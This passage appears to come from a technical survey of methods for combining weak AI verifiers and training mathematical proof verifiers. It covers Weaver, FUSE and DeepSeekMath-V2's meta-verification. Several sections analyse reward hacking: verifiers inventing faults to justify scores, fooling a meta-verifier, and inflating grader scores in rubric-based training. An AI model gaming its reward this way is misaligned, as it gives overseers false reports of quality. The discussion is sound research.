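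These absolute figures need some caution. In a separate experiment comparing fixed and adjustable values of a and b, with 5% of the labels and 10% flipped, ABC-Align scored about 68% on held-out comparisons, although this setting should have been easier than the one where it reached 77%. The methods rank the same in both experiments, but this gap is larger than most of the differences between methods.

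The method also worked for training the solver directly. With DPO, ABC-Align reached 72% accuracy on held-out comparisons using 5% of the human labels. Training on human labels alone reached 64% with 5% of them, 66% with 10% and 68% with 30%. In another experiment, the solver wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The reward came from checking the solution against the known answer where there was one, and from a teacher model's score otherwise. Accuracy on new problems was 72.1% when 5% of the questions had known answers and 75.2% when 30% did, about 1.5 to 2 points above PP-SSL.

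Random flips are an easy test of bias correction because the errors don't depend on the content of the responses. Frankel and colleagues therefore also used real reward models as teachers. These models disagreed with people mostly about style, such as verbosity and formatting. All the results in this table use 5% of the human labels.

| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | Pooled labels | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
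|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling did worse than using human labels alone once the teacher's agreement with people fell to 66%, while ABC-Align remained ahead throughout. ABC-Align gained 5 points even in the last row, where the teacher was an untrained model whose verdicts were no better than guessing, so its labels should have been almost useless. Mixing in uninformative labels may have weakened the updates enough to reduce overfitting to the human ones. If so, a similar effect could account for a large part of the 7 to 12 points gained with the better teachers. The table gives only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the correction reduced the teachers' preference for long responses.

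## Combining several weak verifiers with few or no labels

ABC-Align uses human labels to measure how a teacher's verdicts differ from people's. Some of this measurement is possible without labels if there are several verifiers. When their mistakes are unrelated, two accurate verifiers often agree because both are usually correct, while two poor ones agree little more often than chance. Weaver and FUSE apply this idea to collections of existing reward models and language-model judges.

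### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, give a short derivation. Let y be +1 if a solution is right and −1 if it is wrong, and let v_i be the verdict of verifier i, with +1 for accepting and −1 for rejecting. The quantity of interest is

a_i = E[v_i y] = 2 × accuracy − 1.

A verifier that is right 90% of the time has a = 0.8, and one that guesses has a = 0. If half the solutions are right and errors are symmetric, a is exactly the verifier's correlation with the truth. Calculating it directly requires y, which is unknown. The average product of two verdicts requires only the verdicts, and since y² = 1,

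E[v_i v_j] = E[(v_i y)(v_j y)] = a_i a_j.

The last step assumes that errors are symmetric, so each verifier misjudges right and wrong solutions equally often. It also assumes that the errors are independent, so one verifier's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

One pair of verifiers gives only a product, but three pairs give three equations for three unknowns. Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of solutions, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 65%. The average products are 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, then 0.40 and 0.30. So

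a₁² = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃) ÷ (a₂a₃) = 0.48 × 0.40 ÷ 0.30 = 0.64,

and a₁ = 0.8. The same calculation gives a₂ = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.5, so the three verifiers are right 90%, 80% and 75% of the time.

These accuracies determine how much weight to give each verdict. By Bayes' rule, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is right by accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy), which is 9, 4 and 3 for the three verifiers, and a rejection divides the odds by the same number. If one solution in ten is right, acceptance by all three raises the odds from 1:9 to 12:1, a probability of 92%. If the best verifier accepts and the other two reject, the two weaker verifiers together narrowly outweigh it, and the odds fall by a quarter.

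The idea is older than language-model verifiers. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) applied it to classifiers in general, and suggested that errors might be independent when the classifiers are advisers who have not communicated or algorithms built on different principles. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) added three-way agreement, which makes it possible to estimate separate error rates for right and wrong solutions.

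### Undetermined signs and shared errors

The three equations have a second solution, with values −0.8, −0.6 and −0.5. Verifiers that were right 10%, 20% and 25% of the time would agree exactly as often as the ones above, so agreement alone can't distinguish good verifiers from ones that consistently prefer wrong solutions. Fu and colleagues assume that their sources are better than random on average, which is reasonable for easy questions but less so for questions with a tempting wrong answer. A few labels can resolve the ambiguity. If the first verifier is right either 90% or 10% of the time, checking whether most of its verdicts are right on five labelled solutions from different questions would identify the correct rate with 99% probability.

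Correlated errors are harder to deal with, because the agreement they produce looks like accuracy. Suppose two verifiers are each right 70% of the time (a = 0.4) but always give the same verdict, while a third is independent and right 75% of the time (a = 0.5). The average product of verdicts is 1 for the identical pair and 0.2 for each of the other two pairs. The formula then estimates a = 1 (perfect accuracy) for both identical verifiers and a = 0.2 (60% accuracy) for the third, so the best verifier appears to be the worst. Repeated judgements from one verifier have the same problem, since they share its biases.

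Differences in question difficulty can produce correlated errors even in unrelated verifiers. Suppose three verifiers each have a = 0.9 on easy questions and 0.1 on hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Each verifier's true average a is 0.5, or 75% accuracy. But the average product of two verifiers' a values is (0.81 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.41, and its square root is 0.64, so the formula estimates 82% accuracy.

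*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts as further reasons why language models make the same mistakes. *CARE* (2026) models hidden factors, such as verbosity, that influence every judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge did better than the whole panel's majority vote, because the vote diluted that judge's verdicts with redundant ones from weaker judges.

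### Weaver

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, developed Weaver to choose among 100 solutions to each question. It combines up to 33 open reward models and language-model judges, and uses known answers to about 1% of the questions, which is typically five to ten questions. Each known answer gives labels for all 100 solutions to its question, so five to ten answers give 500 to 1,000 labelled solutions.

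1. **Turning scores into votes.** Some verifiers output a yes or no and others a number on their own scale. Weaver rescales each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1, then uses the labelled questions to choose a cut-off above which a score counts as acceptance.
2. **Dropping poor verifiers.** A verifier that accepts nearly everything gives little information. If between 20% and 80% of solutions are right, Weaver removes verifiers whose acceptance rate is outside that range. If fewer than 20% are right, it removes those that accept more than 80%, and if more than 80% are right, those that accept fewer than 20%.
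3. **Estimating accuracies.** Weaver allows different error rates for right and wrong solutions. If π is the share of solutions that are right, t_i is the share of right solutions that verifier i accepts and f_i is the share of wrong ones it accepts, then independence implies that verifiers i and j both accept a share π t_i t_j + (1 − π) f_i f_j. Weaver takes π from the labelled questions and searches for the values of t and f that best fit the votes of every pair.
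4. **Combining the votes.** Bayes' rule turns the votes and estimated rates into a probability that each solution is right, and Weaver selects the solution with the highest probability.

For example, suppose that 40% of solutions are right, and two verifiers each accept 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Both accept 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 28% of solutions. If their verdicts were independent of correctness and of each other, both would accept only 0.44² = 19%. Weaver assumes the whole excess comes from accuracy, so a shared bias towards long solutions would also raise its estimates of the verifiers' accuracy.

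The labelled set gives only a rough estimate of π. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the solver was right more than 90% of the time on 21% of the questions and less than 10% of the time on 37%. Because accuracy varies so much between questions, an estimate from six questions would typically be off by about 15 percentage points, however many solutions each question had.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver chose among solutions from Llama 3.3 70B and picked a correct one for 93.4% of questions on MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), compared with 83.0% for a majority vote. It scored 94.9% on college-level questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, compared with 84.1% for a majority vote, and 90.2% on the harder MMLU Pro, compared with 74.4%. Weaver scored 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and averaged 87.7% over the four benchmarks, one point above OpenAI's o3-mini.

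The GPQA figure seems too high. *Beyond Strict Verification* (Saad-Falcon and Juravsky) reports 66.4% for what appears to be the same experiment. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran Weaver's code for *FUSE* and got 66.4% on GPQA and 64.1% on GPQA Diamond. They also mention typos in Weaver's published tables. With 66.4%, the average is 86.2%, slightly below o3-mini but still 14 points above the majority vote.

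In Weaver, tuning the cut-off and dropping some verifiers both raised accuracy. Average accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed cut-off of 0.5. Choosing the cut-off with 1% of the labels raised it to 84.5% in one table and 87.5% in another, and using more than 5% of the labels brought no further gain. In a separate test, dropping verifiers with extreme acceptance rates raised the average from 79.4% to 85.2%.

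Weaver's output can also serve as pseudo-labels for training a verifier. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probabilities on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy while using a small fraction of the compute. It learns from 33 larger models without needing a known answer to each question, so this is a direct way to use unlabelled questions to improve a verifier.

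Training a solver with the small verifier was less successful. Saad-Falcon and Juravsky sampled 256 solutions to each of 372 MATH problems from a 1-billion-parameter solver, then trained the solver by DPO on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring solutions. The solver never improved on its performance before training. When the pairs came from the top and bottom halves, 78% contained two right or two wrong solutions. In 64% of the remaining pairs, the right solution had the higher score. Using only the top and bottom quarters raised this to 70%, but the solver did even worse. The verifier could still choose fairly well among finished solutions, where only the top one counts, but DPO also trained the solver on all the mistaken and uninformative comparisons.

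### FUSE

Weaver assumes that verifiers make independent errors. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.03 between verifiers' scores, which they interpreted as useful diversity. But accurate verifiers should agree, because they are judging the same thing. In the derivation above, an average product of 0.03 would correspond to a correlation with the truth of only about 0.17. Lee and colleagues examined right and wrong solutions separately in the same data and found large positive and negative correlations, which would partly cancel in an average.

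FUSE uses no labels and tries to reduce this dependence before estimating accuracies. It relies on a test that needs only the verifiers' scores. Let Σ_jk be the covariance of two verifiers' verdicts and T_jkl the corresponding three-way covariance. If every group of three verifiers has independent errors, then

T_jkl ÷ Σ_jk = −2b(2A_l − 1),

where b is the share of solutions that are right minus the share that are wrong, and A_l is verifier l's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones. The factors for j and k cancel, so the ratio should be the same whichever pair is used. For example, if 70% of solutions are right and verifier l has a balanced accuracy of 0.8, the ratio is −0.8 × 0.6 = −0.48 for every pair. If it is −0.48 for one pair and −0.9 for another, some of the errors are dependent.

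FUSE searches for the cut-offs that make these ratios vary as little as possible. It then uses Jaffe and colleagues' method to estimate b and each verifier's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones. It settles the signs by assuming that more than half of the verifiers are better than random, and it drops verifiers with an estimated balanced accuracy below 0.5.

Next, FUSE uses every possible group of three verifiers (5,456 groups for 33 verifiers) to calculate the probability that each solution is right, and averages the results. Working in threes avoids assuming that all 33 are independent at once. Finally, FUSE uses the averaged probabilities as pseudo-labels to fit a weighted combination of the original scores, and selects the solution that this combination rates highest. It can do this separately for each question, so that differences in difficulty between questions aren't mistaken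 for verifier accuracy.

The test can detect dependence between verifiers, but passing it doesn't prove that they are independent. If every verifier responded to a solution's length and otherwise made unrelated errors, the ratios would still be constant, and FUSE would estimate how well each verifier detects length. Only outside evidence can show that the property the verifiers agree on is correctness.

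Lee and colleagues compared FUSE with three semi-supervised methods that used the answers to 5% of the questions. One was Weaver, and another was logistic regression, which learns a weight for each verifier directly from the labels. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method selected a correct solution.

| Questions and solver | Random choice | Plain average of scores | Weaver (5% labelled) | Logistic regression (5% labelled) | FUSE (no labels) |
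|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama 70B | 42.9 | 60.1 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| MATH500, Llama 70B | 78.0 | 92.4 | 93.4 | 96.2 | 92.8 |
| MMLU Pro, Llama 70B | 69.9 | 87.0 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| GPQA, Llama 8B | 28.3 | 37.8 | 47.1 | 35.9 | 40.5 |
| MATH500, Llama 8B | 49.9 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 88.0 | 83.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1 | 51.4 | 51.2 | 53.4 | 54.3 |
| IMO Shortlist, Qwen3-30B | 53.3 | 63.8 | 62.1 | 60.2 | 63.8 |

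FUSE, which uses no labels, had almost the same average as Weaver across all ten combinations of benchmark and Llama solver, including five not shown here. However, logistic regression was slightly better than both with the larger solver, so once 5% of the questions have answers, the simplest use of them can be hard to beat. Controlling dependence was also important, as the original method of Jaffe and colleagues did worse than a plain average in seven of the ten settings.

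On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, no method helped much. Lee and colleagues kept 649 questions for which at least one of 50 solutions was right, so a perfect verifier would have scored 100%. FUSE scored 54.3%, only 2.2 points above choosing at random. Its lead over logistic regression was about six questions, too few to show which is better. GPT-5.2, one of the seven verifiers, scored 53.5% alone. The four strongest verifiers tended to make the same errors, and combining verifiers cannot correct errors that they all make.

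The IMO Shortlist test used 123 modified problems from the candidate list for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its nine verifiers were similar in accuracy and only mildly correlated, so a plain average was close to the best possible combination. FUSE matched the plain average, while the methods that learned from labels did slightly worse.

Labels can also be misleading when they come from questions that don't represent the test set. In a test that mixed five benchmarks, FUSE beat Weaver by 4.3 points with the smaller solver when Weaver's labels came from all five, and by 6.8 points when they came only from GPQA.

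### Measuring the result

FUSE fixes the sign without labels by making an assumption about the majority of verifiers, and it sets thresholds without labels by searching for independent errors. Either method can fail without the scores showing it, and Lee and colleagues needed known answers to measure how well FUSE worked. Measuring the final verifier therefore still requires a small labelled set, which should be separate from any labels used to choose thresholds.

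The number of labels depends on the precision required. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the standard formula

n = θ(1 − θ) ÷ τ²,

where θ is the accuracy being measured and τ is the standard error. For a margin of 7 percentage points at 95% confidence, τ = 0.07 ÷ 1.96 = 0.0357. In the least favourable case, θ = 0.5, this gives n = 196, which is close to the 200 labels in Kato and colleagues' experiments. Halving the margin would take four times as many.

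The formula assumes independent labels, so 196 solutions should come from about 196 different questions. Measuring how often a verifier accepts wrong solutions takes more labels if wrong solutions are rare. If 10% of 200 labelled solutions are wrong, the estimate is based on 20 solutions. If the verifier accepts 20% of those, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points.

It is tempting to save labels by using a few of them to correct a verifier's many verdicts, as in prediction-powered inference. Choi and colleagues studied this for measuring a solver's accuracy. If a verifier accepts a share q of all answers, a share s of right ones and a share α of wrong ones, the solver's accuracy is

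θ = (q − α) ÷ (s − α).

Errors in estimating s or α are divided by the difference between them, so a verifier that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones needs many labels. Choi and colleagues define label efficiency as the number of labels needed to check the solver directly, divided by the number needed to correct the verifier for the same precision, so the verifier saves labels when this value is above 1.

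Eight models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, giving 56 combinations of solver and verifier. Only six had a label efficiency above 1, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. These figures are optimistic because they rest on the assumption that judgements are unlimited and that right and wrong answers are available in the ideal proportions.

Raw accuracy predicted these savings poorly. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its label efficiency was 0.25, so correcting its verdicts would take four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 judged about 89% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers correctly and had the highest label efficiency, 1.45, which would save about 31% of the labels.

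Accuracy can be misleading here, mainly because GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a verifier that accepted every answer would be 80.5% accurate but useless. If 80% of answers are right, a verifier that accepts 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones is 84% accurate and has a label efficiency of about 0.26. A verifier that accepts 84% of the right answers and 16% of the wrong ones is also 84% accurate, but its label efficiency is 0.55.

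Choosing which answers to check was a more dependable way to save labels. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in the accuracy estimate was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 expected from simple random sampling. This works even if the stated confidence is inaccurate, as long as the groups differ in how often their answers are right. But taking the same number of labels from every group raised the typical error to 4.56 points, because it used too many labels on small groups.

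## DeepSeekMath-V2: from expert-scored proofs to automatic labels

Weaver and FUSE mostly deal with questions that have a short final answer, which proofs lack. DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek-AI released in November 2025, trains a proof verifier on a large scale. Mathematicians scored the first proofs, but in later rounds of training the system labelled new proofs automatically, by running one verifier many times and reviewing its criticisms.

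### Matching expert scores

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They had a DeepSeek language model write proofs and revise them over several rounds, because its first attempts were short and full of errors. Experts then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap got 0. The paper doesn't report how many proofs the experts scored, but there may be far fewer than there are problems.

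The verifier is a language model that writes an analysis of the proof, listing any faults, and then gives a score. Reinforcement learning rewards it with

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's. Giving 0.5 to a proof that the expert scored 0 therefore earns 0.5. An analysis in the wrong format earns nothing.

This reward doesn't depend on which faults the verifier lists. Suppose the third step of a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, and the expert scores the proof 0. A verifier that objects to a sound seventh step and also gives 0 gets the full reward. The formula also encourages compromise scores. If the verifier's evidence gives a 40% chance that the correct score is 0, a 40% chance that it is 1 and a 20% chance that it is 0.5, giving 0.5 gets an average reward of 0.6, while giving 0 or 1 gets only 0.5. The verifier then has to report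 some minor error to justify the 0.5, whether or not there is one.

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a verifier can often be right without following the mathematics. On a set of human-labelled proofs, a simple rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule rejects every proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", and otherwise accepts only proofs containing a row of three hyphens. It works because language models often fail at geometry, and because the models that wrote more of the correct proofs also use hyphens to separate sections.

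Mahdavi and colleagues then trained a judge to match human verdicts on about 3,000 proofs. Its F1 score on a different set of proofs rose from 37 to 69. But on solutions with known final answers, the share of accepted solutions that were right hardly changed, from 60.4% to 62.6%. They suspect that the judge had mainly learned to recognise the style of bad proofs, such as missing justifications.

### Reviewing the criticisms

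To discourage invented faults, Shao and colleagues added meta-verification, in which a second model reviews the verifier's analysis. This meta-verifier judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Experts scored the quality of a set of analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to match those scores. Training of the verifier then continued with the reward

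R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format is 1 for a correctly formatted analysis and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's score. Because the terms are multiplied, the analysis that objects to the sound seventh step now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, provided the meta-verifier notices. The meta-verifier also trains by matching scores, so it could give the right score for the wrong reason. But its task is easier, since the analysis already points to a particular step.

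On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. Meta-verification therefore seems to have improved the verifier's analyses but not the accuracy of its scores. However, the meta-verifier's scores had also been used as a reward in training, so the average would also have risen if the verifier had learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier wrongly approved.

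*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this problem on medical and science questions. When GPT-4o-mini graded the responses during training, the scores it gave rose sharply, but those from a stronger reference panel rose much less and then levelled off. A better grader reduced the gap but did not remove it. Expert scores for a sample of DeepSeek's analyses, before and after the change, would have been more convincing.

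*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for rewarding reasons. It compares two verifiers trained on university-level proofs, one on its verdicts alone and the other on its reasons as well. On 94 held-out proofs, the verifier trained on reasons rejected 72.1% of the invalid ones, compared with 67.3% for the other, and accepted about the same share of valid ones. The test set is small, so chance could explain some of the difference. The model that reviewed the reasons could also compare them with an expert's analysis of each proof, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier doesn't have.

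Kong and colleagues also measured how often a verifier correctly rejects a proof but gives poor reasons. On their full benchmark of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it gave an analysis that agreed sufficiently with the expert's for only 55.1% of them. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had wrong or incomplete reasons.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

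DeepSeek trained its solver with the verifier's score as the reward. The solver tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found faults, so Shao and colleagues required it to follow each proof with a self-analysis. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-analysis 24%. If a proof contains a fatal error, the solver can still receive 0.24 for describing the error accurately, but it receives nothing if it gives the proof a score of 1.

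As the solver improved, its errors became subtler. The verifier often missed them in a single pass, and experts took longer to find them. Shao and colleagues first had the verifier write several analyses of each proof to help the experts. The experts' work then consisted largely of reviewing reported faults, which the model had already learned to do. This led to a procedure without experts:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
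2. For each analysis that reports a fault (a score of 0 or 0.5), the model writes m reviews. The analysis is valid if a majority of the reviews confirm its findings.
3. If at least k of the analyses giving the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If the reviews confirm no fault in any analysis, the label is 1.
5. Developers discard all other proofs or send them to experts.

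Suppose n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2, and three of the eight analyses score the proof 0, two score it 0.5 and three score it 1. Each of the five analyses that report faults gets five reviews. If the reviews confirm at least two of the analyses that gave 0, the label is 0. If they confirm only one of those three, the proof gets no automatic label. It also gets none if they reject all three but confirm both analyses that gave 0.5, because only the lowest score can become the label. If they reject all five, the label is 1.

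This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The experts still influenced the labels, because the verifier and meta-verifier had learned from the experts' earlier scores. Other researchers have used repeated verification to label individual solution steps in mathematics problems that have final answers.

A low label requires a confirmed fault, but a label of 1 requires only that the system fail to confirm one. A label of 1 is therefore little evidence that a proof is correct if the verifier could not have detected a fault had there been one.

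### What repeated passes can and cannot find

If one pass finds a certain fault 30% of the time, 16 independent passes all miss it with probability 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%. Repetition can therefore make a fairly weak verifier thorough. But suppose 10% of faults are undetectable by the verifier, because it misapplies a theorem or always accepts a certain kind of argument. If each pass finds any other fault 30% of the time, the chance that n passes all miss a randomly chosen fault is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7ⁿ, which never falls below 10%.

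| Passes | Faults missed if all are findable | Faults missed if 10% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 73% |
| 4 | 24% | 32% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 15% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 10.3% |
| 64 | almost 0% | 10.0% |

Invisible faults make a larger share of the labels of 1 wrong when the problems are harder, because more of the proofs are flawed. Suppose every sound proof gets the label 1, and so do the 10% of flawed proofs with invisible faults. Then 9% of the labels of 1 are wrong if half of all proofs are flawed, and 47% are wrong if nine in ten are flawed. Training on these labels would increase the verifier's confirmation bias.

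Measurements by Kong and colleagues suggest that the passes are far from independent. Their verifier missed 23% of invalid proofs in one pass and 15% when any of eight passes could reject a proof. Eight independent passes would have missed less than 0.001%. The passes also tended to agree on valid proofs. One pass accepted 81.4% of them, and all eight passes accepted 79.4%. If the passes had been independent, all eight would have accepted only 19%.

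The reviews and the minimum of k confirmed analyses guard against false alarms. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) points out that if one reported error is enough to reject a proof, more passes can only add rejections. If a single pass invents a fault in 5% of sound proofs, 16 independent passes would reject 56% of them. If the reviews threw out nine in ten invented faults, only 8% of sound proofs would have a confirmed fault, and only 0.3% would have the two needed for a low label when k = 2. However, if each pass had a 30% chance of finding a real fault, exactly one of the 16 analyses would find it in 2.3% of cases, and the procedure would leave those proofs unlabelled.

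A majority vote among the analyses would avoid most false alarms, but it would also miss most faults. If each analysis had a 30% chance of finding the fault, a majority of 15 would report it only 5% of the time. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that majority voting made almost no difference.

Their preferred method has the model check the whole proof, then each half and each quarter, and reject the proof if any check finds an error. On 300 olympiad-level proofs, this raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 (the harmonic mean of its accuracy on valid and invalid proofs) from 78.0 with a single check to 84.9, but lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 92.3% to 85.7%. Checking parts separately may expose errors that the model would miss however often it read the whole proof, although this can't correct a mistaken belief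 about a theorem.

### Competition results and internal results

The best evidence for DeepSeekMath-V2 comes from competition problems, because experts graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it also earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

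These results required a large search. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of fully solved problems passed every check, while on the other problems the solver typically identified the real faults. This suggests that faults the checks missed were uncommon at this level, but the sample is small. Even if one in ten passing proofs were wrong, there would be a 12% chance that 20 passing proofs were all correct.

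Experts at DeepSeek also graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. The system did better on the easier half than the version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think that won olympiad gold, and was competitive on the harder half. The scores for other systems came from an earlier paper, so different people graded those proofs, although they followed the same guidelines.

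Two other results depend on DeepSeek's own verifier. On 91 unpublished problems, it gave DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs higher scores than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also scored the solver's proofs of candidate problems for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the scores rose as the solver revised them. The comparison with other models is biased because DeepSeek's solver was trained to score well with this type of verifier and the others were not. In both experiments, a proof with an error that the verifier missed would count as a success.

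No experiment repeats the last two rounds without automatic labels, so the competition results could be due more to the earlier expert scores or to the search than to the automatic labels. The paper gives no agreement rate between those labels and expert scores, reporting only that quality checks showed they "aligned well with expert judgments". It also omits the values of n, m and k and the share of proofs that went unlabelled.

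An agreement rate would be informative because language models still have difficulty grading proofs as experts do. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 leading models on proofs from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, including some with deliberately inserted errors, and found that the models fell short of expert-level agreement.

But expert scores contain mistakes too. Huang, Tang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that experts had marked correct and GPT-5 had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error that the experts missed in nine, and its objection was baseless in only two. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 such objections were baseless. Disagreement with experts may therefore be more likely to reveal an expert's mistake when the verifier is strong.

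### Human checks on slices of data

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also had language models label proofs, but people checked samples of the labels before the researchers used them. Three models gave each proof five verdicts in total, and the researchers kept a label only if all five agreed. They then divided the data into slices by problem source, proof-writing method and the model that wrote the proof. People checked a sample from each slice in up to three rounds, and the researchers discarded the whole slice if agreement fell below 75% in the first round, 80% in the second or 90% in the third.

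They accepted 18 of 30 slices, in which people agreed with 94.3% of the unanimous labels on average. In the 12 rejected slices, agreement ranged from 50% to 87%. In one slice, the models unanimously rejected 13 of the checked proofs, but people agreed with only four of those rejections.

DeepSeek's procedure cannot detect this kind of error. It sends a proof to experts only if the reviews confirm some fault but don't settle the label, so experts never see a fault that every analysis misses. Checking a random sample of proofs labelled 1 would show how common such faults are.

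The human checks in *ProofVerifier* are fairly rough, since each decision to keep or discard a slice was based on 15 to 28 unanimous labels. Yang, Wang and colleagues calculate that a slice which barely passed could have a true agreement rate of about 79%. The 94.3% is probably also a little high, because it was measured on the same samples used to choose the slices, and some slices will have passed by luck.

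The training set contained 20,904 examples, including proofs by people and some deliberately worthless ones. The checks took less than 100 hours, whereas labelling everything by hand would have taken an estimated 1,200. On 238 human-labelled proofs, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.8% for an 8-billion-parameter verifier and from 72.5% to 82.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

A rival 8-billion-parameter verifier, trained on about 3,000 fully human-labelled proofs, scored 64.6% on the same test. It beat the smaller ProofVerifier by 82.0% to 75.7% on a test set from the same source as its training data. Each verifier did better on proofs like those it had trained on, so the comparison doesn't show which labels are better. ProofVerifier's reward depends only on the verdict. A separate model checks that the reasoning is fluent but not that the reported faults exist, so the verifier can still get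 full reward for a correct verdict that cites an invented fault.

### Expert annotations and the bias towards rejection

Kong and colleagues relied more on experts and collected about 2,000 annotations. Their annotators read each proof in full instead of stopping at the first error, and separated fatal errors from ones a small correction would fix. To use the experts' time well, the researchers gave them proofs on which repeated runs of a verifier disagreed.

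Most of these difficult proofs were invalid, and training on them made the verifier reject proofs too readily. To restore the balance, Kong and colleagues had the original models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 then checked the repairs, yielding about 1,200 more valid proofs. The table shows how each change affected results on the 94 held-out proofs.

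| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| After adding difficult annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| After adding repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Accepting only if all eight passes accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

The extra expert labels made the verifier slightly worse overall until the repaired proofs balanced them. The repaired proofs brought the largest improvement, although language models had confirmed their labels. The final verifier also did better than GPT-5.5, which scored 70.6. A labelling procedure that discards uncertain cases could create a similar imbalance. DeepSeekMath-V2 doesn't report how many of its automatic labels were 0, 0.5 or 1.

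Choosing proofs on which a verifier's runs disagree has another drawback. If every run accepts a flawed proof, an expert is unlikely to see it, so the annotations add little information about faults that the verifier consistently misses. This may be part of the reason why eight passes still missed 15% of invalid proofs.

### Step labels from a formal checker

A formal checker provides labels that don't depend on a verifier's scores. In *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes each step of a proof both in ordinary language and in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. The model doesn't see Lean's output, so it can't repair its mistakes. As in AutoPSV, every step before the first rejected one is labelled "correct", and the rest are labelled "incorrect".

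Lean can also reject a step for faulty syntax even when the mathematics is right. A second model therefore reads the error message, tries once to repair the syntax and classifies any remaining failure. The researchers kept a failed proof only if this model classified the failure as a mathematical error. The final dataset has 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 step labels, none of them from human annotators.

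In an audit by another language model, the "correct" labels looked much more reliable than the "incorrect" ones. The auditor disputed only one of 52 "correct" labels, but found no error in 20 of the 47 proofs labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the types of failure that mostly involved formal details. Even in the two largest types they kept, the auditor considered 26 of 60 rejected steps to be sound. DeepSeek's labels have the opposite weakness. Several analyses and reviews support each low score, but a proof labelled 1 may contain a fault that the verifier cannot detect.

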